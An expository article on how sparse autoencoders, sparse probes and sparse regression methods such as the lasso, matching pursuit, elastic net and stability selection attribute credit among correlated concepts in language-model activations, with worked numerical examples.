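# How sparse feature dictionaries and probes attribute correlated concepts in language models

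## Concepts, sparse dictionaries and probes

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long vector of numbers for each token at each layer. Interpretability research tries to establish which concepts those vectors contain. A concept is any property a person can name, such as a passage being in French, a review being positive, or a statement being false. Much of this work uses sparse methods, which explain each vector with as few units as possible, because a person can check an explanation with a handful of terms but not one with thousands. When two concepts usually occur together, this preference for fewer units may lead a sparse method to identify only one of them, blend the two, or identify a concept that plays no part.

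*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) uses the token "short" as its main example. The token contains two concepts, the word "short" and the property of starting with S. If a method can report only one, "short" is more informative, since anyone who knows the word also knows its first letter. But if someone has asked the model to spell the word, "starts with S" is the relevant concept, and a person searching for S-words would count its absence as a miss. Reporting both is complete but uses twice as many units. The right report depends on what the reader wants it for, and sparse methods have their own criteria, which may not match that purpose.

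### Concepts as directions

Researchers call the vector for one token at one layer an activation. Nearly all sparse methods assume that a model represents a concept by a direction in the space of activations, known as a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave this assumption its present currency under the name "linear representation hypothesis". It amounts to a sum:

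$$x \approx c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + \dots + c_d w_d$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $w_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $c_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. For the word "short", the sum would include $w_{S} + w_{short}$ and directions for whatever else the model has computed about the word. The hypothesis concerns only the form in which concepts appear in the activation, so the computation that detects them, such as working out that a passage is in French, may be very nonlinear.

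The linear representation hypothesis holds for some concepts and fails for others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week on a circle. Lee and colleagues doubt that the weak form is specific enough to count as a hypothesis. They also describe an experiment on a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers trained to detect white and black pieces from the model's activations scored 62–75%, while those trained to detect "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. When a linear classifier fails to find a concept, the researchers may only have chosen the wrong concept to test.

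A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a model may have far more than $m$ concepts to represent. It can still represent them if their directions overlap a little, because a high-dimensional space holds an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks kept the two most important and discarded the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, with their directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

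When features overlap, a reading of one picks up some of the others, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two concepts share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the activation is $c_1 - c_2$. Each concept is independently present with probability $p$, and has strength 1 when present. One decoder takes the positive part of the activation as the first concept and the negative part as the second. It is correct unless both concepts are present, in which case they cancel to zero and it finds neither. At $p = 0.01$ it recovers 99% of the variance of each concept, whereas the best linear decoder recovers 50% however rare the concepts are. An average over ordinary inputs would hardly show the first decoder's errors, because the two concepts rarely occur together.

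### Sparse autoencoders

Under superposition a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers learn the directions from data instead. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds activations from a few active units:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation into a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, with one for each learned unit, or latent. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its number in $z$ and adds the results. These directions are the columns of $W_{dec}$, and together they form the dictionary. Whether a latent matches a feature of the model has to be tested.

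An SAE's width is its total number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active per token. One SAE that Chanin and colleagues examined has a width of about 16,000 and an L0 of 59. The largest SAE in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) has 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4 activations.

Training usually minimizes a loss with two terms:

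$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on using many latents. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. The main versions of the SAE differ in how they enforce sparsity.

In the L1 version, $S(z)$ is the sum of the latents' values, and $\sigma$ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero. The sum is easy to train against, but it penalizes large values as well as the number of active latents. For a single latent with a unit-length direction and a correct value of 10, the loss is $(10 - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is smallest at $z = 10 - \lambda/2$. The penalty therefore makes the latent too small by $\lambda/2$, and it sets a latent to zero if its correct value is below $\lambda/2$. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes a second problem. Halving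 every latent and doubling every decoder direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so training has to hold the directions at unit length or prevent this rescaling in some other way.

The TopK version of Gao and colleagues drops the penalty and trains on reconstruction alone. It keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero, which fixes L0 in advance. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant, BatchTopK, that keeps the $kB$ largest values across a batch of $B$ activations, so a complicated token can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold. Values above the threshold pass unchanged, and values below it become zero. The penalty counts the active latents regardless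 of their strength. Because this count changes in jumps, it has no useful slope, so training uses an approximate slope near the threshold.

None of these losses refers to concepts. In the "short" example, let $w_S$ and $w_{short}$ be perpendicular and of unit length. A dictionary with one latent for each needs two active latents to reconstruct their sum, while a dictionary with a latent pointing along the sum reconstructs it equally well with one. The count drops from two to one, the L1 penalty drops from $2\lambda$ to about $1.41\lambda$, and a TopK encoder can use the freed slot for another latent. All three designs therefore favor the merged latent for this token, although it matches neither concept. This explains absorption, in which the latent for "starts with S" does not activate on "short". A dictionary with too few latents may also blend correlated features simply because this improves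 reconstruction, which is called hedging.

### Probes

A probe starts from the concept instead. The researcher collects inputs, labels each one according to whether the concept is present, and trains a classifier to predict the labels from the activations. A linear probe estimates the probability of the concept as

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(v \cdot x + b)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $v$ and the offset $b$. An ordinary linear probe can put weight on every coordinate of the activation. A $k$-sparse probe can put weight on at most $k$ of them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, applied such probes to neurons, looking for more than 100 concepts in seven models. Chanin and colleagues applied them to the latents of SAEs, with $z$ in place of $x$. Either way the procedure has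 two steps: select $k$ units, then fit a linear probe on those units alone.

A probe with $k = 1$ can test a dictionary. Gao and colleagues tried each latent separately on 61 labeled datasets and recorded the best result for each dataset. A good score suggests that the dictionary has a latent for the labeled concept. They concede that the test relies on strong assumptions about which concepts are natural for a model to have.

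### Three meanings of "correlated"

Two concepts are correlated in the ordinary sense if they occur together in the data more often than chance would have it. For concepts that are either present or absent, with frequencies $p_A$ and $p_B$ and joint frequency $p_{AB}$, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{p_{AB} - p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

Interpretability researchers also call features correlated when their directions overlap in activation space. They measure this overlap by the cosine of the angle between the directions, which is 0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones and −1 for opposite ones. One concept may also imply another, as "short" implies "starts with S". The implied concept is then the parent, and the other is the child, which is active only when the parent is.

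| Occurrence in 100 tokens | Directions | Correlation in the data | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in 20, B in 20, both in 16 | perpendicular | 0.75 | 0 |
| A in 20, B in 20, both in 4 | 53° apart | 0 | 0.6 |
| A in 20, B in 20, never both | opposite | −0.25 | −1 |
| A in 25, B in 5, B only where A is | perpendicular | 0.40 | 0 |

When A and B share 16 tokens but have perpendicular directions, B does not affect the reading along A's direction, however often the two occur together. When the concepts are independent but their directions are 53° apart, the reading along A's direction is 0.6 on every token that contains only B. Over all 100 tokens, the readings along the two directions then have a correlation of 0.88, though the concepts have a correlation of zero. A researcher who had only the readings would conclude that the concepts tend to occur together.

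One concept can imply another even when the two are only weakly correlated. The last row uses the frequencies of a toy dataset from Chanin and colleagues, where the child never occurs without the parent, yet the correlation is only 0.40. A rarer child lowers the correlation further. If one token in ten started with S and one in ten thousand were "short", the correlation would be 0.03, so a search for strongly correlated pairs would miss the implication even though it has no exceptions.

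Negative correlation is just as easy to overlook. Two concepts that exclude each other, such as the past and present tense of the same verb, have a correlation of −0.25 if each occurs in a fifth of the data, but only −0.01 if each occurs in a hundredth. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks placed mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. The one-dimensional example of Shi and colleagues suggests that this is because opposite features cancel only when both are present, and mutually exclusive features never occur together.

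So co-occurrence does affect the geometry of features, but the effect depends on how many dimensions are available. In the same toy networks, features that always switched on together received perpendicular directions where possible and neighboring directions when dimensions were scarce. When dimensions were scarcer still, the network kept only a single merged direction, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used more realistic data, training networks to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia. Words that occur together got overlapping directions, which let the presence of "December" help to reconstruct "Christmas". With 200 dimensions, the words formed clear clusters by meaning. With 800, the clusters faded unless training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They attribute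 the difference from the toy result to the data, because a few broad patterns account for much of the variation in real text but not in the toy data. A researcher therefore cannot infer co-occurrence from the cosine between two directions, or the reverse, without knowing a good deal about the network and its training.

### Three kinds of credit

Probes, SAEs and interventions credit concepts for different things. A probe divides credit for predicting a label, and an SAE divides credit for reconstructing an activation. An intervention measures credit for causing an output. The experimenter removes a latent or a direction (ablation), or adds one (steering), and records how the output changes.

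In the earlier example, concepts A and B share 16 of 100 tokens and have perpendicular directions. If the model's output depends only on A, B still gets high predictive credit because it predicts A's label correctly on 92 tokens, with four misses and four false alarms. B also gets at least as much credit for reconstruction as A. Leaving out either concept adds the same squared error, and if B were three times as strong, leaving it out would add nine times as much. But B gets no causal credit, because deleting it doesn't change the output.

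Similar gaps appear in trained networks. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides a clean case because the correct algorithm for the task is known. The paper reports that probes could read off nesting depth, distance and the top of the stack, meaning the most recent bracket still open. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking the model's attention to the top of the stack destroyed it. The two interventions are different in kind, so their effects are not strictly comparable, but the near-zero effect of the first does not depend on that comparison.

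Results from larger models are more mixed. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports decoding accuracies of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 for relations between parent and child concepts in four language models. Scores for causal influence were mostly between 0.35 and 0.7, and one model, Qwen3 14B, often combined reasonable accuracy with little influence. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits the direction of a truthfulness probe into SAE latents. The latents best aligned with the probe were poor guides to what drove the model's answers. Selecting latents by both alignment and how active they were flipped the behavior in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

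### Concepts that never occur apart

Suppose A and B have the same strength $c$ on every input. Their contribution to the activation is

$$c\,w_A + c\,w_B = c\,(w_A + w_B)$$

and only the sum $w_A + w_B$ ever appears in the data. Add any vector $u$ to $w_A$ and subtract it from $w_B$, and every activation stays the same. More data of the same kind cannot help, because each new example contains the same sum. A probe is no better off, since every label for A is also a label for B. An intervention can show that the output depends on some part of the sum, but no input shows which part to call A. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) gives the everyday example of foot size and body height: if the two nearly always vary together in the data, a learner has little reason not to use one number for both.

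A single input that contains A without B shows $w_A$, and subtraction then gives $w_B$. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, note that a couple of such examples suffice in theory, though a method trained on averages may give them little weight. Researchers can sometimes supply these examples themselves, when the concepts co-occur only in the dataset and not in the language generally. Gurnee and colleagues describe a probe for "is a politician". The probe cannot distinguish that concept from "is political" if the dataset contains only politicians and other people, or from "is a person" if it contains only politicians and random tokens. Better negative examples solve both problems.

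Without exceptions, the choice has to depend on something other than the data. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that no unsupervised method can recover the separate factors behind its data without assumptions about both the models and the data. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which an observer sees two outcomes, $u$ and $v$, equally often. On one account, concept $a$ is present three-quarters of the time and produces $u$ with probability 2/3 and $v$ with probability 1/3, while concept $b$ is present the rest of the time and always produces $v$. On another account, concepts $c$ and $d$ are equally common, $c$ always produces $u$, and $d$ always produces $v$. Both accounts fit the observations perfectly,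 but when the observer sees $v$, the first implies that $a$ and $b$ are equally likely, and the second implies that $d$ is certain.

Sparsity is one such assumption, and it favors a single merged latent for concepts that always occur together. Other assumptions can make it possible to identify each concept's direction. Suppose A and B always appear together but their strengths vary independently and are never negative. The activations then fill a wedge between $w_A$ and $w_B$. If each strength sometimes comes close to zero while the other does not, the edges of the wedge reveal the two directions.

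"Short" and "starts with S" are a one-sided case because many words exhibit $w_S$ without $w_{short}$, but none exhibits $w_{short}$ without $w_S$. The data can therefore determine the direction of the parent, $w_S$, but not the direction of $w_{short}$. A dictionary containing $w_S$ and $w_{short}$ can reproduce exactly the same activations as one containing $w_S$ and $w_S + w_{short}$. The first needs two active latents on "short" and the second needs one, so a sparsity penalty favors the second.

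## Which correlated variable a sparse regression selects

Sparse regression is simpler than dictionary learning because the researcher supplies the variables and the method only selects among them. Dictionary training has to learn the units while also determining how much each one contributes. With two or three variables, a short calculation shows exactly which ones sparse regression selects. Some interpretability methods use the same rules. For example, some sparse probes select latents with an L1 penalty, and some SAEs use a greedy rule called matching pursuit as their encoder.

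The standard method is the lasso, which Tibshirani introduced in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). It predicts an outcome $y$ from variables $x_1, \dots, x_p$ with the coefficients $b_j$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,E\Big[\big(y - \sum_j b_j x_j\big)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|$$

The outcome could be a label or a score from the model's output, and each variable could be the strength of one concept. $E$ denotes the average over the data. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1, so that the penalty applies equally to all of them. At the minimum, the covariance between a variable and the remaining error has an absolute value of exactly $\lambda$ if the variable's coefficient is nonzero, and at most $\lambda$ if it is zero.

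### Two concepts that both matter

Suppose $y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2$ plus independent noise, where both effects are positive, $\beta_1$ is the larger, and the two variables have correlation $\rho$. While both coefficients are positive, write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the amounts by which they fall short of the true effects. The covariance rule gives two equations, $d_1 + \rho d_2 = \lambda$ and $\rho d_1 + d_2 = \lambda$, so both shortfalls are the same:

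$$b_i = \beta_i - \frac{\lambda}{1+\rho}$$

Raising $\lambda$ shrinks both coefficients at the same rate until $\lambda/(1+\rho)$ reaches the weaker effect, $\beta_2$. The lasso then drops $x_2$, and the coefficient of $x_1$ becomes $\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2 - \lambda$. The term $\rho\beta_2$ is the part of $x_2$'s effect that $x_1$ can account for.

For instance, let $y$ measure how strongly a model predicts a medical term. The concept "mentions a doctor" has an effect of 1 on $y$, "mentions a hospital" has an effect of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.8. The lasso keeps both concepts up to $\lambda = 0.54$. At $\lambda = 0.6$ it keeps only "doctor", with a coefficient of $1 + 0.24 - 0.6 = 0.64$. Analysts often refit the selected variables without a penalty to undo the shrinkage, which here gives 1.24. This overstates the effect of "doctor" by 0.24 because it includes part of the effect of "hospital".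 The error would be hard to detect from predictions, since the refitted regression still explains 98% of the variance that the two concepts produce together.

A high correlation does not by itself make the lasso drop the weaker variable. If the two concepts were uncorrelated, "hospital" would drop out at $\lambda = 0.3$, a smaller penalty than at a correlation of 0.8. The signs of the effects matter more, because the lasso drops a concept at a much smaller penalty when it partly cancels a correlated concept than when it adds to it. If "hospital" had an effect of −0.3 instead, the shortfall would be $\lambda/(1-\rho)$, or five times $\lambda$, and the lasso would drop it at $\lambda = 0.06$.

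These results seem to conflict with the usual description of the lasso. According to Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, it "tends to select only one variable" from a highly correlated group and does not care which. Sampling noise explains most of the difference. The lasso keeps $x_1$ alone for values of $\lambda$ between $(1+\rho)\beta_2$ and $\beta_1 + \rho\beta_2$, a range whose width is simply $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. In a finite sample, the same formulas hold with the ordinary least-squares estimates in place of the true effects. The difference between those two estimates has a standard deviation of

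$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n(1-\rho)}}$$

for $n$ observations and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. With $n = 100$ and $\sigma = 1$, that is 0.14 for uncorrelated variables and 1.0 at a correlation of 0.98. So two near-duplicates with true effects of 0.5 each might receive estimates of 0.9 and 0.1 in one sample and the reverse in the next. In the first sample, the lasso keeps only $x_1$ for every $\lambda$ from about 0.2 to 1.0. In the second, it keeps only $x_2$ over the same range.

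Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, gave what they believe is the first proof of this behavior. The proof assumes two noisy copies of a hidden variable and an independent third variable whose effect is only slightly smaller than the hidden variable's. As the penalty $\lambda$ falls from a high value, one copy enters the model first, followed by the third variable. The probability that a given copy enters first approaches one half as the sample grows. They also point out that if there are no more variables than observations, some values of $\lambda$ keep every member of a correlated cluster.

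### A concept with no effect

With unlimited data, the lasso never selects a variable that has no effect if there are only two variables, but it can if there are three. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated, and $x_3$ has no effect on $y$ but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. For example, $y$ might be how suspicious a model is of an email, $x_1$ whether the email mentions money, $x_2$ whether it sounds urgent, and $x_3$ whether it is a scam.

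The covariance of $x_3$ with $y$ is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have a covariance of 1. As $\lambda$ falls, $x_3$ therefore enters first, at 1.2, with coefficient $1.2 - \lambda$. The covariance of $x_1$ with the remaining error is then

$$1 - 0.6\,(1.2 - \lambda) = 0.28 + 0.6\lambda$$

which stays below $\lambda$ as long as $\lambda$ is above 0.7. So for every $\lambda$ between 0.7 and 1.2, the lasso selects only $x_3$, and an analyst would conclude that the model reacts to scams. Yet changing $x_3$ while holding the other two fixed would not change the output at all.

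Lowering the penalty further brings in the two real causes but does not remove $x_3$. Below 0.7, the coefficients are $1 - \tfrac{10}{7}\lambda$ for $x_1$ and $x_2$ and $\tfrac{5}{7}\lambda$ for $x_3$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, these are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. The penalty keeps the first two coefficients below their true values, and $x_3$ makes up part of the shortfall while adding less penalty than they would, because its covariance with their sum is 1.2. The L1 penalty favors the merged latent for "short" and "starts with S" for the same reason.

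Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, turned this comparison into a general test, the irrepresentable condition. Let $C_{11}$ contain the correlations among the relevant variables and $C_{21}$ those between irrelevant and relevant ones. The condition requires

$$\big|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta)\,\big| < 1$$

for every irrelevant variable. In words, predict the irrelevant variable from the relevant ones by ordinary regression, reverse the sign of any coefficient whose variable has a negative effect on $y$, and add up the results. The sum must lie between −1 and 1. It is 1.2 in the email example. If urgency lowered suspicion instead of raising it, the sum would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$, and $x_3$ would stay out.

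Zhao and Yu proved that, apart from a technical difference between strict and non-strict versions, the condition is necessary and sufficient for the lasso to select the right variables with the right signs as the sample grows. More data does not help when the condition fails, because it depends only on the correlations between variables and the signs of their effects. Zhao and Yu tested this with 1,000 observations and an irrelevant variable that was two-thirds $x_1$, two-thirds $x_2$ and one-third noise. When the effects of $x_1$ and $x_2$ were 2 and 3, the lasso selected the irrelevant variable first and never dropped it. When the effects were −2 and 3, the lasso excluded it at a suitable penalty.

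In moderately sized samples, the lasso goes from success to failure gradually as the largest sum increases. Zhao and Yu generated 100 sets of correlations among 32 variables, five of them relevant, and ran the lasso 1,000 times on each. It almost always selected the right variables at some value of $\lambda$ when the largest sum was below about 0.8, but rarely did when the sum was above about 1.3.

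How often the condition fails depends on how many variables are relevant. If only one is, the condition holds unless another variable is perfectly correlated with it. More generally, it holds if every correlation is below $1/(2q-1)$ in absolute value, where $q$ is the number of relevant variables. That limit is 0.33 for two relevant variables and 0.05 for ten. In Zhao and Yu's random correlation matrices with half the variables relevant, the condition held in 34% of cases with 8 variables, 1.3% with 32, and none with 64. These percentages show that failure can be common, but they do not estimate how often probes fail, because SAE latents do not have random correlations of this kind and pairs of rarely active latents may be nearly uncorrelated.

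### Greedy selection

Matching pursuit avoids the L1 penalty by adding one variable at a time. It picks the variable with the largest absolute covariance with $y$, subtracts the best prediction from that variable, and repeats the search on the remaining error. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits all the selected variables after each step. The researcher stops after a fixed number of steps or when the error is small enough.

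In the medical example, "doctor" has a covariance of 1.24 with the outcome and "hospital" has 1.1, so the first step selects "doctor" and gives it a coefficient of 1.24. This leaves "hospital" with a covariance of only $0.3 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.108$. If the second step selects "hospital", refitting recovers the true effects of 1 and 0.3, while plain matching pursuit gives 1.24 and 0.108. But an unrelated concept with an effect of just 0.11 would be selected before "hospital". The lasso would add "hospital" first of these two, at $\lambda = 0.54$, and the unrelated concept only at 0.11.

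Greedy selection does worse on the email example. It selects $x_3$ first, with a coefficient of 1.2, and then one of the two real causes, which are tied. After refitting, $x_3$ has a coefficient of 0.94 and the chosen cause has 0.44. With a limit of two variables, the method stops there and explains 78% of the variance, although the two causes, $x_1$ and $x_2$, would together explain all of it. A third step adds the missing cause, and refitting then gives $x_3$ a coefficient of exactly zero, but $x_3$ stays in the selected set.

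*Stability selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2010) discusses a condition from Joel Tropp that guarantees success for orthogonal matching pursuit. It resembles the irrepresentable condition but sums the absolute values of the regression coefficients, so opposite signs cannot cancel. When the condition fails, some set of effects will make the method select a wrong variable, though not necessarily the effects in the data at hand. One remedy is a forward-backward method, which removes variables as well as adding them. It would delete $x_3$ after the third step, when doing so no longer increases the error. *Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithms for General Convex Smooth Functions over A Cardinality Constraint* (2014) reports that such a method provably finds the right variables under a weaker condition than Tropp's. A strict two-variable limit would still rule out the third step, and $x_3$ would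 then not be deleted.

### The elastic net

Zou and Hastie's elastic net reduces competition between correlated variables by spreading weight across them. It adds a second penalty, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2\sum_j b_j^2$, to the lasso's objective and then multiplies the resulting coefficients by $1 + \lambda_2$ to undo the extra shrinkage. The squared penalty is larger for one large coefficient than for two of half the size, so similar variables tend to receive similar coefficients, which Zou and Hastie call the grouping effect. If two variables are identical, the lasso has no unique solution, because any division of the total between them has the same loss. The elastic net gives each exactly half, though every division fits the data equally well.

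For variables that are merely similar, Zou and Hastie proved a bound on the difference between their coefficients before the final rescaling, provided that both coefficients have the same sign:

$$\frac{|b_i - b_j|}{\sum_k |y_k|} \le \frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2}$$

Each variable is scaled so that its squares sum to 1 over the sample, and $y_k$ is the outcome for observation $k$. The bound shrinks to zero as the correlation approaches 1, and it has no term for the variables' true effects.

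Zou and Hastie also showed that the elastic net is equivalent to a lasso in which every correlation between variables is divided by $1+\lambda_2$, while the covariances with $y$ stay the same. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, the correlation of 0.8 in the two examples becomes 0.4, and the correlations of 0.6 become 0.3.

| Method | Doctor (true effect 1) | Hospital (0.3) | Money (1) | Urgent (1) | Scam (0) |
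|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Elastic net, $\lambda_2 = 1$ | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Greedy with refitting, one step | 1.24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| Greedy with refitting, two steps | 1 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.94 |

The penalty $\lambda$ is 0.6 in the medical example and 0.8 in the email example. "Money" and "urgent" tie in the second greedy step, and the table shows the result of choosing "money".

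The elastic net recovers "hospital", but this is correct only because "hospital" has a real effect. If it had no effect, the lasso at $\lambda = 0.2$ would give "hospital" a coefficient of 0 and the other concept 0.8, while the elastic net would give them 0.33 and 0.67.

In the email example, the elastic net selects the two real causes at a higher penalty than the lasso does ($\lambda = 0.91$ instead of 0.7), but it also gives "scam" a larger coefficient at low penalties. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the lasso's coefficients are 0.71 for each cause and 0.14 for "scam", while the elastic net's are 0.61 for each cause and 0.63 for "scam". As $\lambda_2$ grows, each variable's coefficient depends increasingly on its own covariance with $y$, which is largest for "scam". The elastic net is therefore better suited to finding every concept associated with an outcome than to finding the outcome's causes.

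### Stability selection

Another approach is to run the selection many times and keep whatever recurs. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection, the lasso or a greedy method runs on random halves of the data, about 100 times, and the analyst keeps the variables that appear in more than a set fraction of the runs. They found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results. Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false selections is at most

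$$\frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}$$

where $p$ is the number of variables, $q$ is the average number selected per run across the penalties tried, and $\pi$ is the threshold. With 1,000 variables, 28 selections per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is about one false selection.

The main assumption is that all irrelevant variables are equally likely to be selected. "Scam" violates it because, given enough data, the lasso selects "scam" in nearly every half-sample, so even a high threshold does not exclude it. Shah and Samworth, in *Variable selection with error control*, derived bounds for a variant of the method without this assumption. Their bounds count a selected variable as an error only if the underlying selection method, here the lasso, has a low probability of selecting it. A variable that the lasso selects every time would therefore not count as an error, whatever its true effect.

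Meinshausen and Bühlmann dealt with this case using the randomized lasso, which also multiplies each variable's penalty by a random factor in each run. Suppose $\lambda$ is below 0.2 and each penalty in the email example independently doubles with probability one half. "Scam" drops out when its own penalty doubles and at least one of the other two does not. This happens in three runs out of eight, so "scam" appears in 62.5% of runs. The real causes remain in every run, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps both and excludes "scam".

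Their simulations, with 200 variables and 200 observations, agree with this calculation. As in the email example, a third variable was correlated with two relevant ones. Whenever the correlation exceeded 0.5, the ordinary lasso always included the third variable. The randomized version selected it much less often than the two relevant variables, which it chose almost every time. In a test on real gene-expression measurements, they shuffled the values of all but six of 4,088 genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes had no relation to the outcome. A lasso with a penalty chosen by cross-validation included 14 shuffled genes. The randomized lasso with stability selection ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

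Near-duplicate variables cause the opposite error, in which the analyst misses a concept that matters. If the lasso selects each of two copies in half the runs, both fall below a threshold of 0.6, even though one or the other was selected in every run. Faletto and Bien simulated ten variables that each had a correlation of 0.9 with a strong hidden cause, alongside ten weaker causes and 80 irrelevant variables. Any of the ten correlated variables would have predicted the outcome better than any variable outside that group, but the lasso selected many of the weaker causes more often. Their solution is to group similar variables in advance and count the runs that select at least one member of a group. The analyst then learns that the group matters and can use an average of its members for prediction. However, this method doesn't identify which member is responsible, and the result depends on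 sensible grouping.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no way of ranking correlated variables can escape such instability. They consider models trained on variables that fall into correlated groups, where each model $f$ gives variable $j$ an importance $\varphi_j(f) \ge 0$. They ask for a ranking with three properties:

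- It is faithful to a model if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it places one variable of every pair above the other.

The theorem assumes the Rashomon property, which means that for any two variables in a group, one trained model gives more importance to the first and another gives more to the second. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of two variables $j$ and $k$ above the other, say $j$ above $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it must keep this order for every model, including one that gives $k$ more importance, and for that model the ranking is not faithful.

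Faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because a single ranking cannot put $j$ above $k$ and also $k$ above $j$. A tie between them is unfaithful to both models under the definition above. As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the importances over 25 or more independently trained models, which produces ties between interchangeable variables. The average describes what models of this kind tend to use, but any single model may rely on one variable far more than the other.

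The theorem's scope depends on the Rashomon property, which correlation alone does not guarantee in any useful sense. Caraker and colleagues derive the property for variables that are interchangeable in the data, so that swapping them leaves the prediction loss unchanged. They also state that it is inevitable for any correlated group if the training method is random and treats all variables alike. Their argument gives each ordering a probability of one half, which also requires the variables to be interchangeable in the data. "Doctor" and "hospital" have a correlation of 0.8, but their effects are 1 and 0.3, so with enough data nearly every sample ranks "doctor" first. Instability is still common in practice, and Caraker and colleagues found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

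Their separate statement about the lasso is too strong. They write that the L1 penalty "selects exactly one feature from each correlated group", so the ratio of the selected variable's importance to the others' is infinite at any positive correlation. The two-variable solution contradicts this. In the medical example at $\lambda = 0.2$, the lasso gives "doctor" 0.89 and "hospital" 0.19, a ratio of 4.7. It selects "doctor" alone only when $\lambda$ is between 0.54 and 1.24, and it never selects "hospital" alone. If the two effects were equal, the lasso would give both variables the same coefficient at every penalty, given unlimited data.

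Tibshirani's original lasso paper already contained a counterexample. He generated 100 observations of $y = 6x_1 + 3x_2$ without noise, with correlations between $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 0.90, and plotted the two lasso coefficients against each other as he tightened the penalty. The curve was the same at every correlation. Both variables stayed in the model until the coefficient of $x_1$ had fallen from 6 to 3, when the coefficient of $x_2$ reached zero.

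The impossibility theorem does not depend on the statement about the lasso, but correcting it changes how the theorem applies. The lasso has no random seed, so repeating it with the same data and penalty gives the same coefficients unless some variables are perfectly redundant. Caraker and colleagues list deterministic methods that yield a single model as an exception to their result. Conflicting lasso rankings must therefore come from different samples or penalties. They are most likely when two variables have nearly equal effects and a correlation close to 1, because small changes in the sample can then reverse the order of their estimated effects.

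## How sparse probes choose features for a labelled concept

A $k$-sparse probe is a sparse regression that predicts a label, such as whether a text is in French, from a model's neurons or an SAE's latents. Correlated variables therefore cause the same errors in it as in the lasso and in greedy selection. Because the researcher chooses the examples, two concepts may also be correlated in the probe's dataset even if they are unrelated in ordinary text.

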